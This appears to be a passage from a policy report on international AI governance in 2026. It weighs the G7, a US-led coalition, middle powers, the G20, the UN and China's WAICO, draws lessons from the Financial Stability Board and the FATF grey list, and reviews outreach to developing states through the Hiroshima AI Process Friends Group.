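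"The risks associated with frontier AI will not respect national borders," Bailey wrote (Roland, 2026, *AI models pose cyber risks that can threaten financial stability*). An attack could begin in a country with weak defences or slow recovery and then harm others, so differences between countries "may themselves become a source of vulnerability" (Vasques, 2026, *New AI models pose growing threat to the global economy, Bailey warns*). Bailey told firms and authorities to expect more flaws and faster repairs, and he wanted governments to make the safe release of models a priority. In his view, G20 countries lacked systems to manage the deployment of advanced models (The Express Tribune, 2026, *AI-driven cyber risk is top concern for global financial stability, watchdog says*).

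This warning supports Canada's case that someone should examine models before release, and Bailey heads the FSB, the organisation Canada wants to imitate. But he did not ask for a new body in the widely reported passages, and the FSB promised only to consider what it could do "within its mandate and expertise". It can press banks to prepare for an attack, but it has no standing to ask a developer to delay a model.

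### What would carry over to AI

The FSB's permanent secretariat would be the most useful feature to copy, since the G7 has none. A small team could maintain the contact lists, compare reports and keep a record of what happened under the last presidency. In peer reviews like the FSB's, experts from several countries could check whether a government had a working system for receiving incident reports, without seeing any company's secrets. Regional groups, which the FSB also has, would give countries outside the board a way to receive and send warnings.

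The powers behind the Financial Stability Board would be much harder to reproduce. Its members can already license banks, inspect them and demand their records, so they have reliable information to share. Few governments have comparable powers over AI developers, and many AI institutes depend on voluntary access. A technology stability board that relied on these institutes would often be limited to information that developers chose to provide.

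Sharing would also be less reciprocal in AI than in banking. Large banks are headquartered in many different countries, so each regulator has a reason to help the others. In AI, the other G7 members would mainly be asking the United States for information about American models, and would have less to offer in exchange.

Solomon's board would also evaluate models before launch, whereas the FSB does not approve banks' new products before they launch. The board's evaluations would need agreed tests, which the network of AI institutes is still working out. Even the FSB's guidance on AI took four months from consultation to final version, and a developer may release several models in that time.

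The comparison therefore fits a body that gathers warnings and reviews national preparations much better than one that judges models. Canada could make its proposal easier to accept by starting with warnings and reviews and leaving model evaluation to the institutes.

### Better links, a standing group or a new body

Improving links between the existing groups would take the least effort. Each member could name one contact who can be reached at any hour, and the four groups could agree on a one-page form for reporting which model was involved, what it did, how certain the facts are and who may see them. They could also agree in advance what information a financial supervisor may pass to a cybersecurity agency. None of this needs a decision by leaders. However, nobody would be responsible for bringing all the information together, and an arrangement between officials can lapse when a new presidency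 takes no interest in it.

A standing G7 group would give that responsibility to named senior people. They could settle a disagreement between ministries faster than four working groups could, and they could speak to a developer on behalf of several governments. But senior officials are busy, and a group that meets twice a year to adopt conclusions would add little. The group would need a clear rule for when to meet, and support from people who follow the subject every day. Each government would also have to decide who speaks for it. 春夏冬 notes that in Japan, several ministries would have to agree on this before the group began work.

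Unlike the other two, a new body could keep permanent technical staff and admit states outside the G7. It would need money, a host and an agreement on membership, and hosting alone caused the Global Partnership on AI a lot of trouble. If the United States stayed out, the board could still study open models and those that willing companies submitted, but it would see few of the unreleased American models that worry governments most.

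The links are worth building whichever other option members prefer, because a high-level group or a new board would depend on them for information. The planned tabletop exercises would be a good test of whether a standing group is needed, provided that all four existing groups take part. If officials can connect the pieces of an invented incident within a few hours, a standing group may be unnecessary. Otherwise, members will learn from the exercise what such a group should be able to do. A new board makes more sense for slower work, such as reviewing countries' preparations, than for urgent warnings, which should stay with agencies that already have people on duty.

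The high-level group is still only an option, and France has until its presidency ends at the end of December to get the G7 to agree to it. The United States will set the agenda from January, and its willingness to share information matters more than any other member's.

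## Deciding how wide to go: the G7, middle powers, the G20 and the United Nations

An AI safety standard or warning system covers only the governments that take part, so its organisers have to decide whom to invite. The G7 is the smallest of the existing groups. The G20 has 19 countries, the EU and the African Union. In July 2026, 170 countries took part in the first UN dialogue on AI governance. AI executives have also proposed a coalition led by the United States. A few middle powers (states other than the United States and China with real economic or technical weight) have begun to organise their own work.

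### What a small group gains and loses

Scholars of international relations often call a group like the G7 a club. The term comes from economics, where James Buchanan used it in 1965 for people who share a benefit that they can deny to outsiders, such as a private swimming pool. A few governments with similar interests can agree sooner and promise one another more than a large group can. Each additional member brings its own demands and, where decisions need consensus, can block them. If membership is valuable, it gives members a reason to keep the rules and outsiders a reason to accept them.

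The drawback is that states outside the club had no part in writing its rules. They may ignore the rules, copy them because their companies want to sell to members, or set up a rival group. The G7's work on AI has drawn all three responses. Chinese developers do not report on the Hiroshima code, two leaders of the UN dialogue want to build the code into a global baseline, and China has proposed its own organisation.

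AI fits the theory imperfectly. When a developer tests a model more thoroughly under the Hiroshima code, people outside the G7 are safer too, so their governments gain little by joining. Access to frontier models is a better club benefit because a government can withhold it, but among G7 members only the United States has much of it to offer. A small membership also helps only when the members want similar things. All seven G7 states accepted the Hiroshima code, but at most four have signed the Paris Call.

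### Overlap and forum shopping

Natorski starts from a 2024 finding by a UN advisory body that there were "hundreds of guides, frameworks, and principles" on AI but no representative global framework. Only a few states take part in most of the important work. Governments with this much choice can take a question to whichever group is most likely to give the answer they want, a practice known as forum shopping.

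In 2026, governments pursued their AI policies through several different forums. The United States promoted light regulation at the G20 while it held the presidency. France chaired the G7 but took its strongest safety text outside the group, where it did not need American consent. Canada raised AI governance with G7 ministers, G20 ministers and Asia-Pacific leaders within about two months.

Forum shopping lets a government that loses an argument in one forum reopen it in another. It also favours large states, because a small foreign ministry cannot staff every meeting. But overlapping forums are useful when hosts change their minds. For example, Japan and the OECD kept the Hiroshima process going around the New Delhi summit, even though the summit's declaration did not mention it.

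Natorski also describes a scholarly debate about which institutions AI needs. Maas and Villalobos (2023) sorted 47 proposals by function, from building scientific consensus to emergency response and sharing access to AI. Ho and colleagues (2023) proposed four separate bodies, while other scholars would adapt existing institutions. Sorting by function is the most useful idea here for an organiser, because different tasks can have different members. A scientific assessment benefits from wide participation, while an urgent call about a dangerous model needs a few officials who trust one another.

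Companies and civil society groups can give their views in many of these forums, but Natorski finds that states still decide the agenda, the text and what happens to it afterwards. Moving a discussion to another forum therefore changes which governments can block it, but does not give any of them new power over a developer.

### The G7 as the core

John Kirton of the G7 Research Group argues that the events of 2026 gave all G7 members the same interest in coordinating, because Mythos and the American restrictions revealed, respectively, their weak cybersecurity and their dependence. In his view, the United States needs the other members because American companies cannot protect the country's networks or stay ahead of China without help from trusted partners. The companies would also rather follow one set of rules than eight. He adds that members have kept an average of 74 percent of their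 summit commitments in this field, and the United States 76 percent.

The argument about companies is convincing. Brookings reports that at Evian, Dario Amodei asked the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter". The argument about the American government is weaker, because the government restored foreign access to Anthropic's models through a deal with the company that left out the allies. The compliance figures are also inconclusive, because many of the commitments only required members to support or encourage something, and Kirton belongs to the group that awards the scores.

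The G7 does have practical advantages. Its members are home to most of the leading developers outside China, its officials already meet in working groups, and seven governments can keep discussions confidential more easily than twenty. They need no new treaty or budget to start. But these advantages depend on the United States, which can block any G7 text and will chair the group in 2027.

### A coalition led by the United States

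Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind jointly urged G7 leaders at the Evian lunch to back an American-led effort to govern AI through shared rules. According to Quartz (2026), Amodei wanted countries to coordinate limits on chip exports to China, adopt a common framework for access to the most powerful models, and work together on AI in cyberattacks, bioterrorism and intelligence. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) adds that he wanted trade in chips and critical components to exclude China. Hassabis asked for a US-led standards body that would cooperate closely with "the international democratic community".

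Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said that creating standards could help to ensure allies' "ongoing and continued access to the frontier models", according to Axios' *Trump and AI CEOs discuss global AI rules* (2026). Allies would accept common rules, and in return American companies would keep supplying them with the technology. This is the closest any AI proposal has come to a club as economists define it, because the benefit is valuable and the United States can refuse it to outsiders.

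Constantin (2026) also reported, in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, was open to American leadership. Days earlier he had complained about dependence on American models, but a coalition with agreed rules would at least give Canada some say in the Washington decisions it already depended on. President Trump called the meeting "excellent" and said that AI was "both great and could be bad". He announced no coalition, and attendees described the meeting as an exchange of views.

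The executives had interests of their own. A single standard would lower their costs, and a club that excluded China would keep out some of their strongest competitors. Anthropic was also trying to get its models back on the market that week.

A larger problem is that allies also want protection from the United States, which would lead the coalition. If the American government could cut off members as suddenly as it cut off Anthropic's foreign users in June, members would be changing their laws in exchange for access they could lose overnight. The coalition would therefore need a rule that binds the United States, such as a minimum notice period before it suspends an ally's access. Nothing in the accounts of the lunch suggests that anyone proposed such a rule.

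### Coalitions of middle powers

Canada and Britain have been the most active middle powers, though both have tried more to bring the great powers together than to organise without them. At the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen on 18 November, Carney called the lack of global governance an "enormous risk" (Euronews, *Carney warns lack of global governance on AI an ‘enormous risk’*, 2026). He suggested starting with ways to monitor AI and share lessons from incidents, but did not say who would organise this (EconoTimes, *Carney Calls for Global AI Governance After Xi Jinping Talks*, 2026). The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has presented Britain as an honest broker for the AI agreement it wants from its 2027 G20 presidency (Stanciuc, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, 2026).

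South Korea and Singapore have usually worked alongside the G7. Both joined the Global Partnership on AI, the Bletchley testing plan, the Seoul leaders' declaration and the network of AI institutes, as did the United States. Neither was among the first listed signatories of the Paris Call, which the United States did not sign. The Paris Call is only one case, but the pattern suggests that they value working with the United States more than joining a group without it.

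Middle powers have more to bargain with as a group than alone. Several have institutes with experience in testing AI. South Korean companies produce much of the memory used in AI data centres, and the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the most advanced chips. But withholding these products would hurt the countries' own companies first, and the United States could retaliate by restricting access to models or security cooperation.

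The better options for middle powers are those they can carry out with their own staff and money. They could test open models together. Their public bodies could also put the same terms in contracts with AI suppliers, including notice before a suspension and a plan for moving to another model. A supplier might refuse one small country but would find it harder to refuse ten. The coalition still could not examine an unreleased American or Chinese model without permission.

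### The dispute at the G20

*The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that the United States went into a meeting of G20 innovation ministers at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, asking other members not to create new institutions for governing AI. Canada indicated beforehand that it would argue for a balance between innovation and public safety. The US request was a sharp change from the previous year, when South Africa held the presidency and one of its deputy ministers, Mondli Gungubele, told the G20's AI task force that it was there "to shape the architecture of responsible AI governance".

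On 2 September 2026 the G20's ministers agreed on *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (2026). The American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that all 20 members had accepted them after "an enormous amount of work" (IANS's *G20 seals pact on new emerging technologies principles* (2026)). The 24 principles cover research, commercial use and adoption. Under the principles, governments should apply existing rules for each sector where they can, write new ones only to fill gaps, and consider what society loses when a technology arrives late.

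The published G20 principles do not call on members to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI, although The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that they do. The ministers called on members to "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty", while allowing for international discussions, and promoted voluntary cooperation. So the United States seems to have got less than it asked for. A member could support a new AI body without breaking the principles, but it could not cite them in support.

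The ministers also issued a longer statement, in which members affirmed that consumers "will determine which AI models best meet their needs" (G20, 2026). Neither document mentions frontier models, cyberattacks or weapons, even though the head of the Financial Stability Board had warned G20 finance ministers about frontier AI only days earlier. The longer statement does encourage members to "advance measurement science for AI". Britain, which coordinates the network of AI institutes, could use that phrase next year to bring testing into the G20's work without proposing a new institution.

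The leaders have not yet considered any of this. Their summit in Miami is due on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA* (2026), and the host plans to present the principles for formal adoption there. Expectations for the rest of the agenda are low. Patrick's *G20 summit in Miami perfect 'backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting'* (2026) reported in July, citing unnamed sources, that the United States had hollowed out the G20's programme and saw the summit mainly as a setting for talks with China's president.

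### The United Nations

The UN has two new processes on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI assesses evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments together with companies and civil society. The panel presented its first assessment at the first dialogue, held in Geneva in July 2026.

Rebecca Finlay and Costa Rica's science minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, led the dialogue's work on safe and secure AI, and they make the most detailed case for this route in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026). They argue that developers should release new systems only after independent tests against agreed thresholds. They want the UN to write a common baseline for safety from existing texts, including the OECD principles, the Hiroshima code and the Seoul company commitments. They also propose a fund to pay for delegates from poorer countries,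 and trials in which a few countries test AI products under each other's rules.

The baseline is a good use of a wide forum. Governments without an AI institute could see what others already expect of developers, and the G7's code would gain support from states that had no say in writing it. Those states would also have a chance to change it, which matters as much as the wording to critics who think a club of rich countries is the wrong place to make rules for everybody.

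Finlay and Bogantes Zamora acknowledge that the scientists and the diplomats work separately, with no formal way for the panel's evidence to reach the negotiations. They want this fixed before May 2027, by which time developers will probably have released several more generations of models. The UN also cannot make a company submit to a test, and the United States opposes global governance of AI. The dialogue can build broad support for a rule, but the countries where developers are based would still have to enforce it.

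### What China's absence costs, and what its presence would cost

China is home to the strongest developers of open models, and the G7 has no regular way to talk to their government. If one of those models caused an incident, the G7 might learn of it late or from the press, despite its four information channels. The OECD does not accept reports from Chinese companies. China's absence also weakens the case for restraint within G7 countries. In *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, Shlomit Wagman (2026) argues that a company that slows down while its rival continues has "simply lost ground". She considers an understanding between the United States and China essential but not sufficient.

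If China took part, the G7 would lose much of what makes a small group useful. Members would not describe an unrepaired flaw in their banks' software to a government they suspect of spying on them, and they could hardly discuss chip controls aimed at China with Chinese officials in the room. They would also find it harder to keep wording on democracy in their joint statements.

China has not been a particularly difficult partner on general AI texts, however. In September 2026 it joined the G20's innovation statement but accepted only part of a finance statement, because of language on trade imbalances and debt (MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026)). The split at Bletchley, where China joined the broad declaration but not the testing plan, is still a reasonable model. The wide group can agree on which dangers matter, while allies share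 the sensitive details with each other.

On the day of the Evian lunch, China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, called for a global organisation for AI cooperation open to every country. The proposal will appeal to states that the G7 leaves out, and it would appeal to them more if a coalition excluded China by design.

The leaders of two G7 members discussed AI with President Xi Jinping in November 2026. Carney met him on 17 November, and the Canadian government's summary records an agreement to strengthen cooperation on global AI governance. EconoTimes points out that the summary names no body or timetable. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), President Trump said that he and Xi had agreed on a need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account was that AI should remain "always under human control".

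The talks made it easier for other governments to deal with China on AI, but they created no new mechanisms for doing so, and G7 members still talk to China separately. A short understanding among the members about what to tell China after an incident, and what to withhold, would reduce the risk of contradictory messages. It would not require China's consent.

### How a club's rules reach outsiders: the Financial Action Task Force

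At their Paris summit in July 1989, G7 leaders created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to stop drug traffickers from moving their profits through the banking system. Its 16 members were the G7 states, the European Commission and eight other countries, including Australia, Spain and Switzerland. Within a year they had agreed on 40 recommendations for detecting, preventing and punishing money laundering. According to FATF's *Financial Action Task Force* (2019), the group then had 38 members and worked with 205 countries and territories through nine regional bodies. Russia and China have both held its presidency.

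The rules spread in three steps. Members first checked themselves, and from 1991 the FATF monitored whether they were applying the recommendations. Members then began reviewing each other's laws and how well they worked. Later, the FATF began publishing the names of countries with serious weaknesses. FATF's *grey list* (2026) explains that countries on that list have promised to fix the problems within agreed timeframes and accept closer monitoring. The FATF asks all governments to apply stricter checks and countermeasures to countries on its blacklist.

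The grey list carries no formal penalty, but banks and investors enforce it. A bank that handles payments from a listed country faces more checks and a greater risk of trouble with its own regulator, so it may charge more or stop handling them. *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows* (Kida and Paetzold, 2021) estimates that listing cut capital inflows by 7.6 percent of GDP on average, based on data from 89 emerging and developing economies between 2000 and 2017.

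More recently, Lagarda and Verastegui (2026), in *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*, estimated a much smaller fall in inflows, of 1.3 to 2.6 percent of quarterly GDP. They tried to separate the effect of the formal listing from that of steps banks had already taken in anticipation, which may explain part of the difference. Several earlier studies had found small effects or none. Even the lower figure is a heavy loss for a poor country, and countries recovered only 40 to 70 percent of the loss after leaving the list.

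Emerging and developing economies bear most of this cost. The list of 19 June 2026 has 22 entries, including Angola, Haiti, Kenya, Nepal and Yemen (FATF, *Jurisdictions under Increased Monitoring*, 2026). No G7 state is on it, though the British Virgin Islands, a UK territory, are. Countries can get off the list, as Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa did in October 2025 (FATF, 2025). But Lagarda and Verastegui cite researchers who argue that listing can push developing countries into superficial compliance. They also stress that their own results show financial pressure but do not show that money laundering fell.

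Wagman, who used to chair the FATF's risk group, wants a system like the FATF's for AI, in which independent panels would assess both companies and states. Those that met the criteria would gain trust and market access, and the others would face rising costs. She would give the task to a broad coalition such as the G20. Brookings also cites the FATF, but to argue that the G7 should make the executives' standards enforceable.

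The kind of peer review used by the FATF and the Financial Stability Board would transfer to AI fairly well. Listing countries that fall short, as the FATF does, would be harder. The FATF has influence because almost every economy needs international banking. The nearest equivalents in AI are advanced chips, cloud services and frontier models, and a country can avoid some of the pressure of losing access to them by using open models.

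The targets would also be different. Money launderers look for countries with weak controls, so it makes sense to press those countries. Frontier models come mainly from the United States and China, the two states least likely to let anyone list them. A list based on the quality of national AI laws would mostly name poorer states that build no such models, and would penalize them for a danger that begins elsewhere. If the G7 wants to copy the FATF, it should also copy the order in which the FATF acted. Members would review themselves first and publish the results, then offer help to others, and only afterwards discuss penalties with the countries that might face them.

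### When each circle is the better choice

The right circle depends on who has to act, how sensitive the information is, and whether the members already agree.

| Circle | Better choice when | Poor choice when |
|---|---|---|
| G7 | The work needs trust and speed, such as incident warnings, and the United States is willing to share | The rule has to cover Chinese developers, or the United States objects |
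| US-led coalition | Allies mainly want access to American models, and Washington accepts limits on its power to withdraw it | Allies mainly want protection from American decisions |
| Middle powers | They can do the job with their own institutes, money and contracts | The job requires unreleased American or Chinese models |
| G20 | A general rule needs both the United States and China, and the host supports it | The details are secret, or one member is determined to block them |
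| United Nations | The aim is a shared scientific assessment, or a baseline that every state can help to write | The matter is urgent or confidential |

An organiser can start with a small group and widen it later. This works best when the first members apply the rules to themselves, when outsiders gain something by joining, and when newcomers can still change the rules. The Financial Action Task Force met the first two conditions early on, but many of the countries on its lists were not members when the rules were written.

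Widening too early also has drawbacks. If three institutes have not yet made a test method reliable, discussing it among 170 governments will not improve it. The small group should finish the method, publish it and then take it to the G20 or the UN. But when the decision is about how much risk the public should accept, governments outside the G7 have a claim to take part from the first draft, because people in every country would live with the result.

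In 2027 the American presidency of the G7 and the need for consensus in the G20 will limit these choices. Governments that want stronger rules than either group will accept can work through a coalition of middle powers, if they choose tasks they can complete without the two countries that build most frontier models.

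## Bringing developing states in

G7 members negotiated the Hiroshima code among themselves. When the G7 leaders released it on 30 October 2023, they also told their ministers to consult governments outside the group, "including developing and emerging economies" (G7, 2023). The code was already finished by then, although ministers had until the end of the year to complete the wider policy framework. The G7, and Japan in particular, has since sought these governments' support through invitations to meetings, a group of supporting states called the Friends Group, and help with skills, data and computing power.

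### Invitations to meetings

A guest at a G7 summit can put its case to the leaders in person and sometimes add its name to a text. At Evian, for instance, Egypt, Kenya and South Korea supported the statement in which the leaders asked officials to share more information about frontier models. But a guest cannot block a text. The presidency chooses the guests and the sessions they attend, and the next presidency may invite different guests.

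The AI summits have given states outside the G7 more influence. India co-chaired the Paris summit and hosted the next one in New Delhi, so it could make access to AI resources a theme of the New Delhi declaration. It could not do this at the G7, where only members hold the presidency.

### What a Friend undertakes

Fumio Kishida, then Japan's prime minister, announced the Friends Group at an OECD ministerial meeting in May 2024. More than 49 countries and regions had joined by then, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. By August 2026, the group included 69 countries and the EU, 春夏冬 reported.

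Members of the Friends Group commit to very little. *Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting*, from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, defines the group as "a voluntary framework of countries supporting the spirit of the Hiroshima AI Process". Kishida said that members would work to implement the guiding principles and the code, but the ministry's description doesn't require them to pass a law, pay a fee or report on progress. Joining is so informal that the date can be unclear. The ministry's *News & Updates* records Cambodia's entry in September 2024, while Cambodia's Ministry of Post and Telecommunications dates it to May.

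In return, officials from a Friend state can compare policies with other governments, meet AI companies and researchers, and take part in training. The group had met in person twice by March 2026, both times in Tokyo. It also meets online.

Friends can comment on how the G7 and the OECD apply the code, but they have no vote on it. At the second Tokyo meeting, the OECD announced a pilot of its revised questionnaire for companies. A seat in the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), which decides by consensus, gives a government more formal influence. GPAI's plenary discussed the OECD's plans for the questionnaire in November 2025, according to Japan's communications ministry. Brazil has a seat in GPAI but was not a Friend when the Friends met in March 2026, while Kenya and Nigeria are Friends but have no GPAI seat.

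### Who has joined

*Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners’ Community* (2025), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists 57 countries. Switzerland had joined by December 2025, and the Philippines, Senegal and Peru by mid-February 2026, according to the ministry's next update. The table sorts these 61 countries by region and by the World Bank's income groups of July 2025.

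| Region | Countries | High income | Upper-middle income | Lower-middle income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Europe | 32 | 31 | 1 | 0 |
| Asia and the Pacific | 14 | 6 | 3 | 5 |
| The Americas | 8 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Africa | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Middle East, with Türkiye | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 61 | 43 | 9 | 9 |

Seven in ten of these Friends are high-income countries, and none is a low-income country. The 27 EU states make up 44 percent of the list. The table does not include the eight countries that joined between February and August 2026. Even if all eight are developing countries, 43 of the 69 Friends, or 62 percent, are still high-income.

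The group has recruited best in South-East Asia, where nine of ASEAN's eleven members had joined by February. It has done worst in Africa, where four of 54 countries had joined (Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and Senegal). Six of the world's ten most populous countries were missing: China, Pakistan, Brazil, Bangladesh, Russia and Ethiopia. South Africa, which had just chaired the G20, had not joined either. The group looks more representative by population, because India, Indonesia and Nigeria together have almost two billion people.

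Membership has grown faster than attendance. About 40 countries and regions sent representatives to the first meeting in Tokyo, in February 2025. A year later, only 34 of the group's 66 members attended the second, according to *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2026). Brazil sent an observer.

Nine countries took part at ministerial level in 2026. Five were middle-income countries (Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia and Peru), and Japan was the only G7 member. Some developing states evidently think the group is worth a minister's time. The other G7 governments seem content to leave the work to Japan, which is a risk because the group has no budget or permanent staff of its own.

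### The partners' community and the Action Plan

Companies, public bodies and international organisations can join a parallel group, the partners' community, which Japan launched at the first Tokyo meeting. Partners are supposed to help governments understand and apply the Hiroshima process and to encourage developers to report to the OECD. They take on no financial or other obligations. The community grew from 16 members in February 2025 to 52 in October 2026.

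A government with few AI specialists gets free contact with companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies get to meet officials who may later regulate them or buy their products, so a ministry should not treat a partner's training course as neutral advice. Only two of the 36 partners in February 2026 were based in developing countries: Impact AI of South Africa and Infosys of India.

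At the second Tokyo meeting the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group (2026) adopted an Action Plan for the coming year, which members carry out voluntarily. Half of it concerns AI governance, and the other half concerns the use of AI in the economy and public services. Several of its projects are new and fairly specific:

- Singapore and Japan are to compare the Hiroshima code with ASEAN's own guide to AI governance.
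- Thailand is to co-host a workshop where South-East Asian officials test an OECD toolkit for writing AI policy.
- The World Bank and Japan are to run an AI Academy in Japan, with courses on skills, infrastructure, applications in several languages, and "small AI".
- Japan's development agency, JICA, is to expand an online AI course for developing countries and support joint research between local talent and industry.

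Egypt also helps lead the governance seminars, alongside Japan, Singapore and several companies. Japan is the only G7 government that leads a project, although expert centres in Canada and France contribute and Britain co-hosts the Thai workshop.

Other entries mainly describe what companies were doing anyway. Autodesk, an American maker of design software, lists the transparency cards it has already published for its products, and Anthropic lists its Transparency Hub. The Friends Group did not produce this material, though it may be useful to officials.

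The UN Development Programme (UNDP) has made the largest promises. It plans to help more than 20 countries prepare for AI and to support 14 governments with computing access and technical training for African infrastructure. It also intends to mobilise 10 billion dollars, which it hopes will lead to 40 million jobs and a trillion dollars of economic growth by 2035. The plan does not identify who would provide the money, so the 10 billion dollars is a fundraising target for now.

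### What developing states ask for

African governments want the means to build AI themselves. The African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy puts development first and calls for computing infrastructure, African data and skilled workers. In the Africa Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, adopted in Kigali in April 2025, governments proposed a $60 billion investment fund. The declaration also recognises the "exponential pace" at which AI is developing and spreading (quoted in Natorski), which gives governments a reason to want computing power soon.

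Kenya's national strategy for 2025 to 2030 has similar priorities. Its three pillars are digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Brazil's 2024 AI plan sets out about 23 billion reais of investment over four years, including a supercomputer and language models trained on Portuguese data. India subsidises computing time for its researchers and start-ups, and used the New Delhi summit to seek wider access to basic AI resources.

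These governments also want to help make the rules. In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, China, Egypt, India and South Africa, called for global AI governance centered on the United Nations, where, unlike in the G7, every state has a vote.

Some researchers doubt that access to foreign technology is enough. In *Algorithmic Colonization of Africa* (2020), the Ethiopian-born cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that imported AI tools suit African problems poorly, hold back local products, and leave the continent dependent on Western software and infrastructure. On this view, free access to an American model could make these problems worse if it drives local developers out of business. Even so, a hospital that needs a working system this year might reasonably choose the imported one.

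### What the G7 offers

At Kananaskis in June 2025, the G7 leaders promised to help close digital divides by working more closely with developing countries. They planned to work through initiatives including AI for Development, the AI Hub for Sustainable Development, Current AI, the Friends Group and FAIR Forward, a German programme that supports open AI training data in local languages. Coordinating programmes that already have staff and partners is quicker than creating a new one, but it makes the pledge hard to measure because a government can count work it would have done anyway.

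The UN's Global Digital Compact, which member states adopted on 22 September 2024, addresses many of the same issues. Yoichi Iida, who chairs the Friends Group, summarises the compact's commitments on digital divides as easier internet access, better skills, and wider use of digital public goods, which are open resources such as free software and data. States are to carry out the commitments by 2030, and the General Assembly will review the compact in its 82nd session, starting in September 2027. Like the Kananaskis pledge, the compact is not legally binding, but developing states took part in negotiating it and can use the review to ask what rich countries have done.

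Almost all governments support teaching AI skills in developing states. In July 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted by consensus a resolution on building AI capacity, co-sponsored by 145 countries, including all the G7 states, China, Indonesia and Brazil, according to *AI Diplomacy*, from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. Computing power and votes are harder to share, because providing computing power costs money and sharing votes means giving up influence.

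| What developing states ask for | What the G7 and its partners offer | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Skills | Courses, seminars, study visits and an AI Academy | Enough places for countries with large young populations |
| Computing power | UNDP support for 14 governments, and training on infrastructure | A stated amount of computing time, and a named funder |
| Local-language data | FAIR Forward, courses on multilingual applications, and research with ASEAN countries | Steady funding for data that local institutions control |
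| Access to frontier models | Nothing in the Action Plan | Terms of access, and notice before anyone withdraws it |
| A vote on rules | Discussion in the Friends Group, and seats in GPAI for a few | Any vote on the Hiroshima code |

Japan has made the most offers outside the G7's own programmes. Between August and December 2025 it announced AI partnerships or training with India, ASEAN, Central Asia and African countries. The foreign ministry says its aims include meeting these countries' needs and "promoting the global expansion of Japan's AI business".

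A programme Japan ran in March 2026 combined the two aims. Japan invited AI officials from Brazil and six South-East Asian countries for a week, during which they attended the Friends Group meeting, visited research centres and met staff of Japan's AI safety institute. The schedule in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Visit Program to Japan for AI Policy Officials from the Global South* (2026) also lists four sessions at which start-ups pitched their products. The visitors may find a useful farming or health product this way, but they would be wise to compare it with products from elsewhere before they buy.

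### A competing offer from Shanghai

On 16 July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to set up the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* names Brazil, Russia and Serbia among the founders. Eight more countries joined soon afterwards, bringing the total to 37. Thirteen of the 37 are African, compared with four on the February list of Friends.

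WAICO puts capacity building first. It also plans to match countries that need AI technology with suppliers, encourage open-source work, and support the UN's role, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*. SESEC is a European project that follows technical standards in China. Unlike the Friends Group, WAICO is an independent organisation founded by agreement between states, with a decision-making council and a secretariat.

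These features answer some of the complaints about the G7, at least in principle. Whether small members will have real influence is uncertain, since WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance after the ceremony. China proposed the organisation and hosts its headquarters. SESEC leaves open whether members will shape WAICO's work or adopt Chinese standards. Critics similarly ask whether Friends are simply adopting the G7's standards.

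Many governments see no need to choose between the two groups. Nine of the 61 Friends have also joined WAICO: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Kenya, Laos, Malaysia, Senegal, Serbia and Viet Nam. Fudan University (2026) records that Brunei and Viet Nam signed on 31 July, more than a year after becoming Friends. Both groups require little of their members, and a state that belongs to both can accept training from Japan and China and see which is more useful. The G7 should therefore not assume that a country has taken its side by becoming a Friend.

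### Invited to half a meeting

The digital ministers' online meeting of 20 October 2026 had two agenda items. France invited Brazil, Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea to the item on protecting young people online. Only G7 members and the OECD took part in the item on AI security.

France proposed an international platform for scientific cooperation on the risks young people face online, and talks on setting it up are to follow. The five guest countries heard about the plan before its design was settled, so they have a chance to influence what the platform studies and who runs it. Their experience is also relevant, because Brazil, India and Kenya have many young internet users.

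There is a good case for discussing the security item in a small group. Ministers may speak more openly about weaknesses in their systems when fewer governments are listening, and a group that might later exchange urgent warnings needs to build trust. But the published statement covered types of risk, existing institutions and a possible new group only in general terms. Little of it appears to have needed secrecy, although ministers may have discussed more than they published.

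Differences in expertise or commitment also do not easily explain which countries were left out. Egypt, India, Kenya and South Korea are all Friends of the Hiroshima process, which the ministers used as a basis for their talks. Kenya and South Korea helped to found the international network of AI institutes, which the ministers named as a source of technical work.

France could have split the security item in two. The guests could have joined a discussion of what counts as a serious incident and how to report one, since their definitions will eventually have to match the G7's for any warning system to work. Members could then have met alone to discuss particular models and weaknesses.

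### Adopting rules that others wrote

A wider objection to the G7's outreach is that it asks developing states to support rules they had no part in writing. Friends endorse a finished code, and the G7 can then cite 70 supporters as a sign that the code has worldwide backing. At the October meeting, for example, Japan's communications minister, Hisayuki Fujii, offered to use the Friends Group to share the G7's values globally, but he did not describe it as a way for Friends to change those values or the code.

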